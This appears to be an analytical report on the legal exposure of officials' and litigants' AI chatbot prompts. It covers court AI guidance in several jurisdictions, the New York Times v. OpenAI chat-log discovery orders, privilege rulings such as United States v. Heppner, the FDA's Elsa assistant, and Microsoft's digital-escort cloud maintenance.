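The US judiciary sent interim guidance to all federal judges and staff on July 31, 2025, but has never published it. The public knows it mainly from a letter to Grassley by Robert Conrad, director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025).

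Senior judges in England and Wales publish their guidance on AI. The current version, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025), came out in October 2025 and was still on the judiciary's website in August 2026.

The High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, adopted a policy on AI use for its district courts in July 2025. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* sets out the policy's ten guidelines. Asianet Newsable's *Kerala High Court Slams Brakes on Use of ChatGPT, AI Tools* gives a fuller version of the clause on confidential input.

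| | US federal courts | England and Wales | Kerala district courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Suggestions | Guidance | Mandatory, with possible discipline |
| What users must keep out | Exact wording unpublished | Anything private, confidential or not already public | Facts of the case, personal identifiers, privileged communications, any litigation document |
| Where that applies | Unpublished | Public chatbots | All tools the courts have not approved |
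| Tools allowed | Tools that each court approves locally | Tools the user has found to be secure; staff on government laptops also need a manager's approval | Tools that the High Court or India's Supreme Court has approved |
| Stated ground | Experiment while preserving the courts' integrity and independence | Anything typed could become public | Identifiers and privileged communications must stay confidential |
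| Devices | Unpublished | Work devices | Any device, including personal ones |
| Follow-up | Users consider whether to disclose AI use | Users report accidental disclosures | Courts record every use of AI |

The American column contains little because Conrad's letter mentions recommendations on the "confidentiality and security of Judiciary data" but does not describe them. A litigant therefore cannot check whether a clerk who pastes a draft into ChatGPT has ignored the guidance. The rules also vary because each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, as Judge Xavier Rodriguez told Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

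The judiciary's AI task force had made 30 recommendations by September 2026 and expected to produce further work within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report.

The English guidance for judges sets a clear and cautious rule, but its explanation is partly wrong. It says that public chatbots remember every question and use the information to answer other people. The model itself does not store prompts, so a judge's prompt could reach other users that way only if the provider trained a later model on it and that model then repeated it, which is unlikely for a passage that appeared once in training. Intruders, people with court orders and the provider's reviewers are more likely to read it. A judge who knew this might turn off training and conclude that there was no more risk. The guidance guards against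 that mistake by telling judges to assume disclosure even with the chat history off.

The guidance on suitable tasks is harder to put into practice. It describes AI as useful for summarising long texts and composing emails, but as a poor way to do legal research. Case papers and judges' emails are mostly private, so the confidentiality rule keeps them out of public chatbots. Abstract legal questions are safe to type, but the guidance discourages using AI for them. A judge can follow both the confidentiality rule and the advice on tasks only with a secure tool. The Judiciary of England and Wales included a section on Microsoft's Copilot Chat in the previous version, from April 2025, but the October version omits it and names no approved tool.

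Kerala's policy avoids this problem by allowing only approved AI tools. It applies to interns, so it would have covered the student in New Jersey, but it does not apply to the High Court's own judges. Since November 1, 2025, the state's trial courts have had to record witness testimony with an approved speech-to-text tool, Adalat.AI, according to Onmanorama's *All trial courts in Kerala to use AI tool for witness depositions* (2025). The pilot included a court that hears cases of sexual violence against women and children. The confidentiality of witnesses' testimony there now depends partly on how Adalat.AI stores it, which a ban on ChatGPT does not affect.

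The High Court of Gujarat, the second in India to adopt an AI policy, has since addressed data storage. Its policy, which TaxGuru reproduces, distinguishes public tools from enterprise tools, whose providers must agree by contract to limit how they store, share and train on the court's data. Users may not enter unreported orders or details of pending cases into a public tool. Even in an approved enterprise tool, they may not enter the identities of witnesses in pending criminal cases or anything under a confidentiality order. The division is sensible because a contract makes exposure less likely but does not reduce the harm to a witness if it happens.

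### Leaving out the names

A case described to a chatbot can be identifiable even without names, though many judges would say that removing them is enough. Suppose the intern in the CorMedix lawsuit had written that shareholders accused a small drug company of misleading them about the approval of a solution that prevents catheter infections in dialysis patients. That solution was CorMedix's main product, so anyone with a search engine could identify the company in seconds, and the public docket would show who the judge was. If the intern then asked for help explaining why the complaint was strong enough to proceed, anyone reading the log would know the likely ruling.

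How well an anonymised description hides a case depends on how many pending cases fit it. Thousands fit a landlord's claim for unpaid rent, but very few fit a teachers' union's challenge to a state ban on diversity programmes in public schools, and perhaps only Wingate's does if the judge is weighing a temporary order that week. Each detail that improves the chatbot's answer also reduces the number of matching cases, which is already small for the unusual cases where a judge most wants a second opinion.

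If a chatbot log is tied to a judge's name, someone trying to identify the case behind a prompt can search her own docket of perhaps several hundred cases instead of the whole country's. Even an ordinary rent dispute may be the only one of its kind there. A saved history also lets a reader combine details from different days, so a prompt that is vague on its own can become specific when read with a later one.

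Removing names still helps against a contractor who rates a single chat detached from its account, because the contractor has no reason to look up the parties and would probably not recognise them. It helps much less against a trader or litigant who has something to gain and already suspects which case it is.

Of the court rules in Kerala, England and New York, only Kerala's are known to bar entering the facts of a case into a public chatbot, with or without names. In England, a judge may enter facts that are already public. That is reasonable for the facts, but it does not address the question the judge asks about them. New York's state courts are stricter than England's about facts, because their staff may not enter private information, even from a public document, into AI programs that the courts do not manage, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges,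 Staff*.

Gujarat allows only general research in public tools. Under that rule, the intern could have asked what shareholders must prove to show that a company knew its statement was false, a question that applies to hundreds of lawsuits. To learn whether these shareholders had proved it, the intern would have had to use a tool the court trusted with the facts or ask a law clerk.

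## The New York Times lawsuit: chat logs as evidence

A lawsuit can expose officials' prompts even if their institution is not a party to it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to build their AI products. In April 2025 the case and about a dozen similar suits by publishers and authors went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence.

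The publishers say that ChatGPT sometimes repeats their articles to users word for word. The chat logs are the best evidence of how often this happens. They are also relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying is fair use, because they show what else people do with ChatGPT.

### The preservation order

In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to stop OpenAI from deleting any chats. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside the chats that users had deleted, or anonymise them. By May the company had still not told her whether it would. On May 13, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI in an *Order* to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" until she ruled otherwise. This included data that OpenAI would have deleted because a user asked or a privacy law required it.

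OpenAI asked her to reconsider, and she declined within days because she thought it was too early to weigh the burden against the need, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan). Law360 (2025) reported that Stein kept the order in force in June.

The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT, the Team plan for small organisations, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the Edu version for universities, or API customers with zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI told its users on June 5, more than three weeks after the order (VentureBeat, 2025). An official who deleted a chat from her personal account in late May would have assumed it would be gone within 30 days. An agency whose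 software used the API on standard terms would have assumed the same about its data.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on October 9, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Deleted chats from Canadian officials may therefore still be in legal storage, whereas those from British officials were held for a summer.

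### Twenty million conversations

The publishers and OpenAI separately disputed the handover of chats. The publishers asked for a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025 and for 120 million in July, then settled for the 20 million that OpenAI offered. They wanted a large sample because, by their own estimate, only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations had anything to do with their articles. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 would contain one to six relevant conversations, and a sample of 20 million would contain 200 to 1,200.

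The sample covers consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but the publishers wanted all of it. On November 7, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, with users' identifying details removed.

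OpenAI took its objections to Stein. In the first, OpenAI (2025) argued that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations were irrelevant and that Wang had not asked whether the demand was proportionate. It cited a 2021 case against Noom, a weight-loss app, in which another judge of the same court had ordered a keyword search before anyone handed over users' chats. It also relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which an appeals court ruled that a regulator had no right to wiretapped conversations unrelated to its case.

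In its updated objection, OpenAI (2025) also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused its request for Times employees' chats with ChatExplorer, a tool built on OpenAI's models. The newspaper was in court and could claim a reporters' privilege, but any official whose conversation was in the sample did not know it was there and had no chance to object.

By then Wang had explained her reasons more fully. She wrote that conversations reproducing an article were relevant to the publishers' claims and that the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defence. On that reasoning every conversation is relevant, whatever its subject. She found the burden small because OpenAI had already spent months removing identifying details. She called users' privacy concerns sincere but thought three safeguards addressed them: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying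 details, and a protective order.

Stein affirmed Wang's orders on January 5, 2026, writing that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). He found the wiretap case different because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI (Pearl Cohen, *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery*). He also held that no precedent required a judge to choose the least burdensome method.

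OpenAI's search proposal would have protected officials better, and the Noom case suggests that a different judge might have accepted it. But OpenAI would have controlled the search, and Data Privacy and Security Insider observes that the other side cannot then check whether the results are complete.

The unrelated conversations ended up helping OpenAI's defence. In October 2026 it told Stein that its expert had found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one per 830,000 conversations (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)). Both sides asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and he had not ruled by November.

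### Copies made for internal research

On March 9, 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, in two sets of 78 million and 10 million. The logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*). Wang told the parties to agree on how to remove identifying details, according to her order as quoted by the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). They were to discuss the privacy terms in a confidential conference (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*).

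These logs were separate copies for OpenAI's own use. In a motion filed in July, the publishers say that by June 2023 OpenAI had stripped 78 million conversations of personal details for its research on repeated text (News Plaintiffs, 2026). If so, deleting a chat later that year probably did not delete the research copy, which no longer had the user's name on it. OpenAI resisted producing this set for months, then said in May 2026 that the publishers had been able to inspect it since April 2025. Unless its resistance was a tactic, the company did not know exactly which copies it had or where they were.

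The motion asks the court to punish OpenAI for obstruction. News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer conversations after the Times sued and kept deleting them after the preservation order. They say that OpenAI deleted more than a million conversations chosen for the sample and replaced them with others. They also allege that OpenAI took no steps to obey the order, which is hard to reconcile with the agreement they signed in October 2025. That agreement mentions data tables that OpenAI created in response to the order.

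OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026)). No ruling on the motion seems to be public. Until one is, someone who deleted a chat in the summer of 2025 cannot know whether OpenAI kept it.

### What de-identification leaves in a prompt

De-identification removes the details that tie a record to a person. OpenAI told Stein that its process removes names, contact information and identifying numbers, but was not designed to remove private information that does not identify anyone.

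A transport official might give ChatGPT her name and office telephone number and ask for talking points. She might explain that her minister wants to close two northern ferry routes in June, after the regional elections, and that the finance minister fears this will break up the coalition. De-identification would remove her name and number, but it would probably leave the ferries, the month, the reason for waiting and the ministers' disagreement, which a cabinet would want to keep secret. Those details would also reveal which country it was.

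In its filings, OpenAI cites a 2006 case in which the internet company AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on Wang's order, argues that having 20 million chats makes it far easier to connect one with another. That is less of a danger in a random sample, because few people have more than one or two conversations in it.

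Heavier redaction would better protect confidentiality, but it would also make the logs useless as evidence. OpenAI used an AI tool to black out more than 19 billion items, or roughly 950 per conversation, in the sample it first produced in December 2025. Wang called the result "unusable", and in January OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions.

The protective order is meant to protect sensitive information that remains in the chats after de-identification. Such orders limit who may see the evidence, usually to lawyers, their experts and the court, and forbid them to use it outside the case. The publishers' lawyers could therefore read about the ferries but could not tell the newsroom. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it also uses access controls designed to prevent the Times from copying and printing chats unrelated to the case.

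A protective order does not stop people from reading the material, however. Anyone who breaks the order faces penalties only after the breach, which would not help the transport minister. Wang also told OpenAI to give the same sample to the authors' lawyers, which added more readers.

### A ministry's share of a random sample

How likely is it that a particular institution's prompts are in such a sample? If a ministry's staff have 50,000 consumer conversations in a pool of 20 billion, a random sample of 20 million takes one conversation in every thousand. The expected number from the ministry is therefore

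50,000 × 20 million ÷ 20 billion = 50.

The sample would usually contain between 36 and 64 ministry conversations, most of them harmless. If one ministry conversation in a hundred reveals an undecided policy, the sample has about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one such conversation.

This calculation assumes that every conversation is equally likely to be chosen and that all 50,000 are in the pool, meaning that staff had them in the right two years and did not delete them. The real pool was "tens of billions", so 20 billion is a low figure, and with 50 billion the expected number falls to 20. The real sample was also not purely random, because the publishers chose the conversations from a list of dates and other metadata, and OpenAI replaced some of them.

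The table applies the same assumptions to the larger samples that the publishers first wanted, and to a subpoena that names the ministry's accounts.

| Demand | Expected ministry conversations | Chance that a given one is included |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million (ordered) | 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 120 million (sought in July 2025) | 300 | 1 in 167 |
| 1.4 billion (sought in May 2025) | 3,500 | 1 in 14 |
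| Subpoena for the ministry's accounts | 50,000 | Certain, if still stored |

The people who receive a random sample are also not looking for the ministry's secrets, whereas someone who issues a subpoena is. The subpoena would normally produce conversations with names and dates, so the reader could follow a decision from day to day.

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI searched for accounts associated with nearly 90 web domains, most of them small news sites, and agreed to preserve those accounts' chats wherever the users were. It could presumably do the same with a ministry's domain without difficulty, though this would miss staff who signed up with a private email address.

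The law may be a bigger obstacle. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops American email providers from giving message contents to private litigants without the user's consent, but it is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. A company suing the ministry would therefore probably ask the ministry for the chats first. The ministry could then claim a privilege, unless using the chatbot had already waived it.

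### Promises to delete

For more than four months, the preservation order required OpenAI to keep data it would normally have deleted within 30 days, under the legal exception to its deletion promise. An institution that relies on a deletion period is therefore assuming that no court will order the data preserved before the period ends, even in a case the institution has never heard of.

Zero data retention gave customers better protection. OpenAI told customers with zero-retention contracts that the order did not affect them because it had never stored their prompts and answers. A court cannot make a provider hand over logs it never kept, but these contracts have exceptions.

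A court might still order a provider to start storing data. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for file sharing, to keep user data that had only passed through its servers' memory. Wang's order was narrower, covering only logs that OpenAI was already making and then deleting.

Enterprise customers' chats were also excluded from the order, but for a less secure reason, since those chats do exist on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said it did not have "possession, custody, or control" of them, the test for what a party must produce in discovery, and Wang confirmed the exclusion at a hearing. Another judge could decide otherwise, especially if enterprise chats were the best evidence in a case.

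### The proposal for an "AI privilege"

On June 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the case showed the need for "something like 'AI privilege'". He thought talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Such a privilege would go further than a protective order, because it would normally keep the conversation out of the case. OpenAI relied on privacy and proportionality in its objections and did not ask Stein for such a privilege.

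The argument for it extends the reasoning about candour in *United States v. Nixon* to anyone who asks a chatbot about an illness, a debt or a legal problem.

Stein's remark that users disclosed their chats voluntarily is a weak objection on its own, since patients also talk to their doctors voluntarily. The listener's obligations matter more. Doctors and lawyers have professional duties of secrecy and can lose their licences for breaking them. OpenAI would have to change its rules on staff access and training before it was comparable to them.

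A privilege also keeps evidence from people who need it. In *Nixon*, the justices warned against creating privileges lightly because they obstruct the search for truth. Here, the privilege would have protected OpenAI, which proposed it, because the logs are evidence of what its product did with the publishers' articles. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by giving the privilege only to users and making exceptions for fraud and other crimes. But users in a de-identified sample could not claim it themselves, so the provider would have to claim it for them.

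An AI privilege could also distort how officials work in public institutions. Attorney-client privilege, unlike the deliberative process privilege, does not generally give way to a litigant's need for evidence. If an AI privilege worked like attorney-client privilege, a minister who wanted to keep her doubts about the ferries from the islanders' lawyers would have more protection if she confided in a chatbot than in her own civil servants.

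## United States v. Heppner: whether using a chatbot gives up privilege

Many institutions already have their own privilege and need to know whether an official loses it by typing protected material into a chatbot. The best-known American ruling on this question is *United States v. Heppner*, issued in February 2026 by the Manhattan federal court that is also hearing the Times lawsuit.

Bradley Heppner was the chairman of GWG Holdings, a financial company that went bankrupt in 2022 and left thousands of small investors with worthless bonds. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target, he used Claude to write reports on the facts and law he might argue in his defence. His lawyers had not suggested this, though he later shared the reports with them. FBI agents searched his home that November and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Heppner claimed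 privilege, and the prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until Judge Jed Rakoff ruled. On February 10, 2026, Rakoff ruled for the prosecutors.

### Rakoff's reasons

Attorney-client privilege protects communications that are between a client and a lawyer, kept confidential, and made to obtain or give legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) found at least two of these three elements missing.

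Judge Rakoff wrote that Claude is not a lawyer and that this alone defeated the privilege claim. Some commentators had argued that this shouldn't matter because a chatbot is a tool like a word processor. Rakoff replied that using a word processor doesn't make a document privileged either, and that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship".

Judge Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential, relying mainly on Anthropic's privacy policy for consumers. Under that policy, Anthropic collects users' prompts and Claude's outputs, uses them for training and may disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". It could disclose them in connection with a dispute even without a subpoena. Rakoff cited Judge Stein's finding, five weeks earlier, that ChatGPT users had disclosed their conversations voluntarily.

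Rakoff thought the purpose of the exchanges was a closer question, because Heppner's lawyers said Heppner had used Claude to talk to them. But they had not told him to use it, so Rakoff considered whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which disclaims giving any. If the lawyers had told him to use it, Rakoff wrote, Claude might arguably have counted as their agent. Courts have long extended the privilege to accountants who help a lawyer advise a client.

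Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that the doctrine covers only what lawyers or their agents prepare, and he disagreed with a 2021 decision of his own court that read it more broadly.

### The weight of the privacy policy

The policy was not essential to the result, since Rakoff had already found that Claude not being a lawyer was enough to defeat the privilege claim. It matters more in a footnote about information that Heppner's lawyers said he had received from them and typed into Claude, and which might therefore already have been privileged. Rakoff answered that Heppner had waived any privilege in that information by sharing it with Claude, as he would have by telling any other outsider. This is the most worrying passage for a regulator, because an official who pastes a draft decision into a chatbot also starts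 with protected material.

The New York City Bar Association, in *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Privacy, and Privilege*, urged courts not to treat a standard privacy notice as decisive. Email and cloud companies also warn users that they may have to obey a subpoena, and lawyers have long been allowed to store client files with them. If that warning ended confidentiality, hardly anything stored with a company would be confidential. The association admitted that the comparison has limits, because a chatbot is designed to engage with what the user writes and a storage service is not. Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs an AI company, published a similar critique of the ruling. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends Rakoff's ruling against their critique.

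The policy was also weak evidence about Heppner's own account. According to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era*, the prosecutors never documented which terms governed the account, and Rakoff ruled before the defence could file a brief in opposition. Anthropic did not train on most consumer chats until it changed its consumer terms in August 2025. If Heppner wrote his reports before the change, Anthropic probably never trained on them. But Anthropic did store the chats, and the bar association expects the stored log to be what matters in many privilege disputes.

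### Michigan and Colorado

In Detroit, also on February 10, Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to make Sohyon Warner hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT. Warner, who had no lawyer, was suing Gilbarco for employment discrimination. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Patti (2026) found that Gilbarco had asked too late, that the material was barely relevant if at all, and that the work-product doctrine protected it anyway. He wrote that a litigant waives that protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way likely to put it in an adversary's hands. He called ChatGPT and similar programs "tools, not persons, even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background".

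On March 30, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell extended the same protection to Archie Morgan, another discrimination plaintiff without a lawyer. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, accepted that public chatbots collect prompts for training, but did not think this ended every expectation of privacy. She pointed out that Gmail users have not given up all confidentiality just because Google holds their messages.

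The judge was stricter about other people's confidential information. Morgan had apparently put V2X's confidential documents into an AI service, so she ordered him to identify the service. She also barred both sides from entering such documents into any AI service unless the contract forbids the provider from training on them, limits disclosure to what the service needs, and lets the user delete them. She acknowledged that this would rule out most free and low-cost chatbots, at least for now.

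| | *Heppner* | *Warner* | *Morgan* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the chatbot | A defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | A plaintiff with no lawyer | A plaintiff with no lawyer |
| Type of case | Criminal | Civil | Civil |
| Protection decided on | Attorney-client privilege and work product | Work product | Work product |
| Effect of using the chatbot | Waived any privilege in what he typed | No waiver | No automatic waiver |
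| What the other side got | The documents | Nothing | The name of the AI service |

The rulings differ mostly because the judges were applying different law. Sharing a secret with almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection survives unless an adversary is likely to get the material. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI’s Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that Patti did not rule on attorney-client privilege. The federal rule for civil cases also protects what a party prepares herself, and people who represent themselves have no lawyer to direct them. Dominguez Braswell used both points to distinguish *Heppner*.

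She and Rakoff do disagree about whether a provider's right to store and use prompts leaves the user any confidentiality. All three decisions come from trial courts, and none binds another judge.

### Appeals and later cases

A jury convicted Heppner of fraud and of making false statements to auditors on May 7, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (2025). The court postponed his sentencing in October without setting a new date, and he reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, 2026, *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*). The appeal might not settle the privilege question. Rakoff had suggested that using the Claude documents at trial could cause problems, according to Law360's *USA v. Heppner*, and an appeals court has little reason to rule on evidence that played no part in a conviction.

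In a more recent decision, a district judge held that the prompts an expert's team used to choose which documents she reviewed were part of the basis for her opinions, so the other side was entitled to them (Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026)). No complete record of the prompts existed. Competition agencies rely heavily on expert economists in court, so this ruling could matter to them as much as *Heppner* does. An agency whose economist searches the companies' emails with a chatbot would want a full log of the prompts, and a short retention period could hurt its case.

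### The privilege a regulator would claim

The deliberative process privilege does not require a lawyer, so Rakoff's main ground against Heppner would not matter to a regulator. To use the privilege to withhold a document under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency has to show that the document is pre-decisional and deliberative, and that it passed within or between agencies.

*To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) explains the first two elements. A record is pre-decisional if it was created before the final decision and was meant to help someone make it. A record is deliberative if it reflects the agency's internal reasoning, for example by giving a recommendation or opinion. In the paper's example from the Clinton White House, a sentence suggesting that the president could announce a new child-care corps was deliberative, but one estimating how many prisoners received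 benefits improperly was not.

The merger official's question about the weak points of her draft is probably both pre-decisional and deliberative. The market shares she pasted in with it are facts, which the deliberative process privilege usually does not cover. In *Warner*, Patti noted the same weakness. A lawyer's compilation of facts can be work product, but the deliberative process privilege may not protect a factual summary in a government file.

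Separating deliberative material from the rest of a long chat history would take time. Larooij and Graus tested whether AI could do this, using 4,502 sentences from the Clinton files. On a small model that an agency could run itself, their best method found 80 percent of the deliberative sentences, but almost half of the sentences it flagged were not deliberative, so a person would still have to check everything.

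A document also loses the privilege if an agency expressly adopts it as the reasoning for its final decision. An official who copies a chatbot's paragraph into the published ruling makes that paragraph public, but she probably has not adopted the rest of the conversation.

### Outside consultants and the Klamath case

An AI provider is not an agency, so a regulator will have the most trouble meeting the requirement that a document stay within government. Courts have relaxed this requirement for outside consultants. When an agency hires an expert to advise on a decision, appeals courts usually treat the expert's report as if an employee had written it, because the agency needs frank advice from both.

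The Supreme Court set a limit on this in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001). The Interior Department was deciding how to divide scarce water in a river basin in Oregon and California, and the Klamath and other tribes had sent it their views. An association of farmers who used the same water asked for the documents, and the Court ruled unanimously that the department could not withhold them as internal.

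Justice David Souter wrote that a typical consultant represents neither its own interest nor another client's when it advises an agency. The tribes, by contrast, were asking for water that other people also wanted. Souter left open whether even paid consultants count as insiders, although appeals courts have continued to treat them that way.

### Is the provider a contractor or an outsider?

An agency with an enterprise account could argue that the provider fits Souter's description well. The agency pays it to process text on the agency's instructions, under a contract that normally forbids training on that text. The provider usually has no interest in whether two supermarket chains merge and isn't arguing for either of them, so it may be more neutral than a human economist with a consulting firm and a reputation to protect.

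The agency could go further and argue that there is no consultant. If Patti is right that chatbots are tools, the official's prompt is a note to herself and the output is her software's product, like a total in a spreadsheet. Many agencies already keep their internal email on Microsoft's servers, and this does not make it correspondence with Microsoft.

A journalist or merging company seeking the chat would answer that a provider also stores prompts for its own purposes, such as detecting misuse. Under a consumer account, the provider contracts with the official, not the agency, and may train on what she writes. It may also be selling the same service to the merging companies' lawyers.

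*Klamath* would help the requester most if the provider had a stake in the decision. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff report on the investments that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had made in OpenAI and Anthropic. If staff had asked Copilot to find weaknesses in a draft of that report, they would have been getting advice about Microsoft from a Microsoft product. A court could still call Copilot a tool, but the requester could argue that its advice was no more disinterested than the tribes' letters.

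*Klamath* is about advice that comes into an agency, so it bears mainly on the chatbot's output. A prompt sends information out, which raises the question of waiver. In 1997 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the White House had waived its privilege over particular documents by voluntarily showing them to outsiders, but not over related documents. Patti's reasoning and Rakoff's footnote conflict on whether typing a draft into a chatbot counts as showing it to an outsider.

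### The FDA's assistant, Elsa

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new medicines can be sold, and companies send it trade secrets and unpublished trial results. In June 2025 it gave its staff Elsa, an AI assistant for reading, writing and summarising, which they could use to compare drug labels, speed up reviews of trial plans and choose sites to inspect. The FDA said that Elsa ran in GovCloud, a cloud environment for government work, that all information stayed within the agency, and that the models did not train on data from the companies it regulates. The health news site STAT reported that Elsa was based on Claude and that the consulting firm Deloitte was developing it.

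On that description, Elsa is a strong case for treating AI suppliers as contractors. FDA regulations let the agency share non-public data with contractors under a written agreement and only for FDA work. Contractors' employees then face the same legal restrictions and penalties for disclosure as FDA staff. Heppner had no comparable arrangement with Anthropic. Elsa also seems to give the model's developer little chance to collect prompts for its own use. The consumer policy troubled Rakoff because it allowed that collection.

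The promise about training addresses only some of companies' possible concerns, because the announcement did not cover how long the FDA keeps staff prompts or which contractors can open them. The promise was also about industry's data, with no mention of the reviewers' own opinions, which the deliberative process privilege protects.

There is a good argument against letting the FDA keep Elsa's logs private. In July 2025 CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa cite studies that did not exist. A company whose drug the FDA rejects would have reason to ask whether a reviewer relied on such a study, and the log might be the only evidence. A litigant's need for a document can override the privilege, and a judge might well find that need strong enough here.

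### The merger draft under two accounts

Suppose the competition official works for a US agency, which would normally have to sue to block the merger, and the companies or a newspaper ask for her chat. The table shows how the rulings would apply to that chat.

| Question | Consumer account | Enterprise account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the privilege cover the pasted facts? | Usually not, if separable | Usually not, if separable | Decided by courts |
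| Does it cover her question about weak points? | Probably | Probably | Settled test, but applying it to prompts is inference |
| Does the output count as internal advice? | Doubtful | Probably, unless the provider has a stake in the merger | Inference from *Klamath* |
| Did typing in the draft waive the privilege? | Yes on Rakoff's reasoning, no on Patti's | Probably not | Inference from rulings on other protections |

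The National Association of Attorneys General warned in May 2026 that courts had not yet settled how to treat an enterprise AI tool that a client uses on a lawyer's instructions. It also advised state attorneys general to prepare for public records requests for AI logs. Several cities in Washington state had already released such records to a journalist, Nate Sanford, and later reporting showed that a city employee had used AI in awarding a contract.

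The result in the consumer column depends on whether the agency allowed the official to use that account. The privilege belongs to the agency, and courts have generally refused to treat an employee's unauthorised disclosure as a waiver. The privilege may therefore survive if an official breaks the rules by pasting a draft into her own ChatGPT account, but an agency that tells its staff to use consumer accounts may lose it. This gives agencies a reason to ban consumer accounts, although a ban would not stop the provider from storing what an official typed in breach of it.

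The merger official may also have a better protection, the work product doctrine. If her agency expects to go to court, the doctrine may cover prompts written by its lawyers or by staff working for them. It can protect facts as well as opinions, and the protection survives disclosure to anyone who is not an adversary or likely to pass the material to one. Even on Rakoff's narrow reading, it would cover prompts that a lawyer had asked for. An FDA scientist reviewing a drug application in the ordinary course of business usually could not claim it, so she depends much more on the deliberative process privilege.

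An agency relying on an enterprise contract should also be able to prove that the contract covered the particular chat. The prosecutors in *Heppner* won with a consumer policy that they never tied to the defendant's account. Dominguez Braswell ordered anyone using AI on confidential documents to keep written proof of the provider's terms. An agency that did the same could show a court which terms applied when its official pasted in her draft.

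## Foreign engineers on Pentagon cloud systems: insider access and breaches

Even when an agency can prove which contract covered a chat, it still depends on the provider's workers to respect that contract. The best-documented warning about them comes from cloud maintenance rather than chatbots. In July 2025 the American newsroom ProPublica reported that Microsoft had spent nearly a decade using engineers in China to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems.

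### How digital escorting worked

The Defense Department lets only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents work with its most sensitive cloud data, but Microsoft's engineers are spread around the world. Officials suggested hiring Americans to maintain the federal cloud. Indy Crowley, who negotiated for Microsoft, told ProPublica that this would have made the cloud too expensive for the government. Microsoft instead put an American with a security clearance, called a digital escort, between each foreign engineer and the system.

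A job began when an engineer in China took on a request for technical support, such as a firewall update. An escort in the United States picked up the request and met the engineer on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the work and sent the commands, and the escort pasted them into the federal cloud. Because the engineer never typed into the system, Microsoft could state that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". But the engineers did learn details of how the federal cloud worked, which a hacker could use.

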